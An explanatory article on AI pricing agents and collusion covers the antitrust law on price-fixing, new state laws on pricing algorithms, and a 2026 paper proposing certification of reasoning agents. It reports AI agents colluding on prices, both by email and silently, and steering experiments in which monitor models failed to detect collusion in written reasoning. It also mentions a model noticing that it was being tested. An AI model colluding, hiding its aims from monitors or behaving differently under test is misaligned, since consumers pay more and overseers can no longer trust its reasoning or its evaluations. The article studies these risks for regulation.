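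Telling a model not to collude can raise its prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small DeepSeek model charged 1.67 on average when told to maximise profit and 1.90 when also told to avoid collusion. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the price to 2.07, above the monopoly price. Profits fell, so the extra instructions seem to have made the model worse at pricing rather than better at colluding. The same instructions worked better on GPT-5.4. Telling the small model that someone would monitor its behaviour and reasoning lowered the price to 1.57, while fines imposed by another copy of the model lowered it only to 1.64.

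A regulator could also try to change the mix of agents in a market. Keppo and colleagues suggest encouraging competing firms to use different types of algorithm.

### What the law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, applies only when firms have made an agreement. Firms that watch each other's prices and independently decide to charge the same are generally within the law, even if their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. The vending-machine agents' emails about a $2.15 minimum price are the kind of evidence prosecutors look for, but the GPT-4 sellers raised prices without communicating and so left no such evidence.

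Most legal disputes so far concern software that several competitors share. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, described the department's thinking in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He compared such arrangements to a wheel, with the software as the hub and each firm's contract with it as a spoke. The outcome of a case usually depends on whether there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves.

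Courts have ruled differently on claims that competitors used pricing software to collude. In December 2024 a Seattle court let a case against the software company Yardi proceed as a claim of price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. Other courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves.

The best-known settlement involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Since November 2025, RealPage has had to use rental data at least 12 months old and accept a court-appointed monitor. It can still recommend rents, since the US Department of Justice objected to the sharing of confidential data rather than to algorithmic pricing itself.

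Glad expects language models to raise the same questions. A model could be the hub of a cartel if two competitors gave it confidential data and followed its recommendations, each understanding that its data would influence the other's prices. Glad also warns firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance." On this view, intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge, and a lawyer's approval is no defence.

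An owner might tell an agent to maximise profit and never read the emails in which it fixes prices. Glad's test is whether a person "knowingly used a system" to do something unlawful, and this owner arguably didn't. The speech proposes no new legal theory for such cases.

European Union law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement (Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). But it too allows a firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee, so the firm that controls it is responsible for what it does.

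American states have begun to pass their own rules. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a "common" pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing somebody into adopting the price it recommends. An algorithm is common if it has at least two users and relies on competitors' data, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. Ryan, Loring and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing Risk*, add that the law makes lawsuits over such conduct much easier to start. Two shops that each give their rival's public prices to the same commercial language model might meet the definition, but without an agreement or coercion they would probably not break this law.

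In October 2025 New York amended its antitrust law to restrict landlords' use of pricing algorithms, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States state antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* (2025). A separate New York law requires companies to disclose certain algorithmic prices to customers, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation (Skadden, *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*, 2026). By September 2026 Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey also had restrictions (PYMNTS, *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes*), though they target different practices.

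### Should agents need a certificate?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that laws based on agreement and intent can't deal with agents that collude silently. It proposes that regulators assume reasoning agents will collude, and require firms to show otherwise before the agents can make market decisions. An agent would have to price competitively in simulations that resemble its future market. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so developers couldn't train models to pass them.

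The proposal relies on behaviour because a model's written reasoning may not reveal collusion. To test this, the researchers found the moments in earlier runs that most raised or lowered future profits. They used the model's internal activity at those moments to build a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to its internal calculations while it wrote.

Steering towards competition lowered the average price to 1.49, almost the competitive level. Steering away from competition raised profits 78% of the way to the monopoly level. But a language model that read the reasoning estimated the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% in every case. A total of seven judge models failed to detect the change.

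This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can fail to match how it sets prices, but the researchers had deliberately altered the model. The reasoning may be more informative in ordinary use, since Fish and colleagues raised GPT-4's prices just by adding a sentence about price wars to its plan.

Glad is more optimistic about finding evidence, because every query to a pricing model leaves a log and many engineers and managers see how the software works. In January 2026 the Justice Department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information about rigged online car auctions. Logs and insiders can show what people did with a competitor's data, but they are much less useful if the agent learned to keep prices high without anyone intending it.

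One objection to certification is that tests in simple laboratory markets may reveal little about behavior in real ones. The paper argues that collusion should be easier in real markets because conditions there are more stable, with familiar competitors and predictable seasons. This argument is only partly convincing, because real markets can also have more sellers and less information about rivals, both of which lowered prices in earlier experiments.

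Another objection is that the rule would be stricter for software than for people, who may legally follow a competitor's prices. According to the paper, the law tolerates this because people find silent collusion difficult and courts find it hard to prove. If software makes silent collusion easy, the reason for tolerance disappears. But GPT-5.2 mostly failed to reach cartel-like prices when Tran and Yu tested it, so the evidence doesn't support a presumption against every reasoning agent.

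Courts could instead punish unusually high prices regardless of intent. But according to the paper, high prices often have innocent causes, so courts would punish some lawful firms and miss some cartels. Certification has an advantage here because the tester knows the competitive price in a simulation.

Firms have little reason to reject tools that raise their profits, and suppliers have little incentive to make any other kind. This is a problem for the approach some critics prefer, which is to rely on better technology and competition between AI suppliers.

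It is also unclear what a certificate should cover. In Garra's tests, the same model charged 1.73 with one prompt and 1.40 with another, so testing the model alone would reveal little about how a particular firm's agent will behave. A regulator would have to test the prompt and the data feed too, and repeat the test whenever the firm changed either. Even then, some agents would probably detect that they were being tested, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the vending-machine games, and keeping the questions secret wouldn't prevent that.
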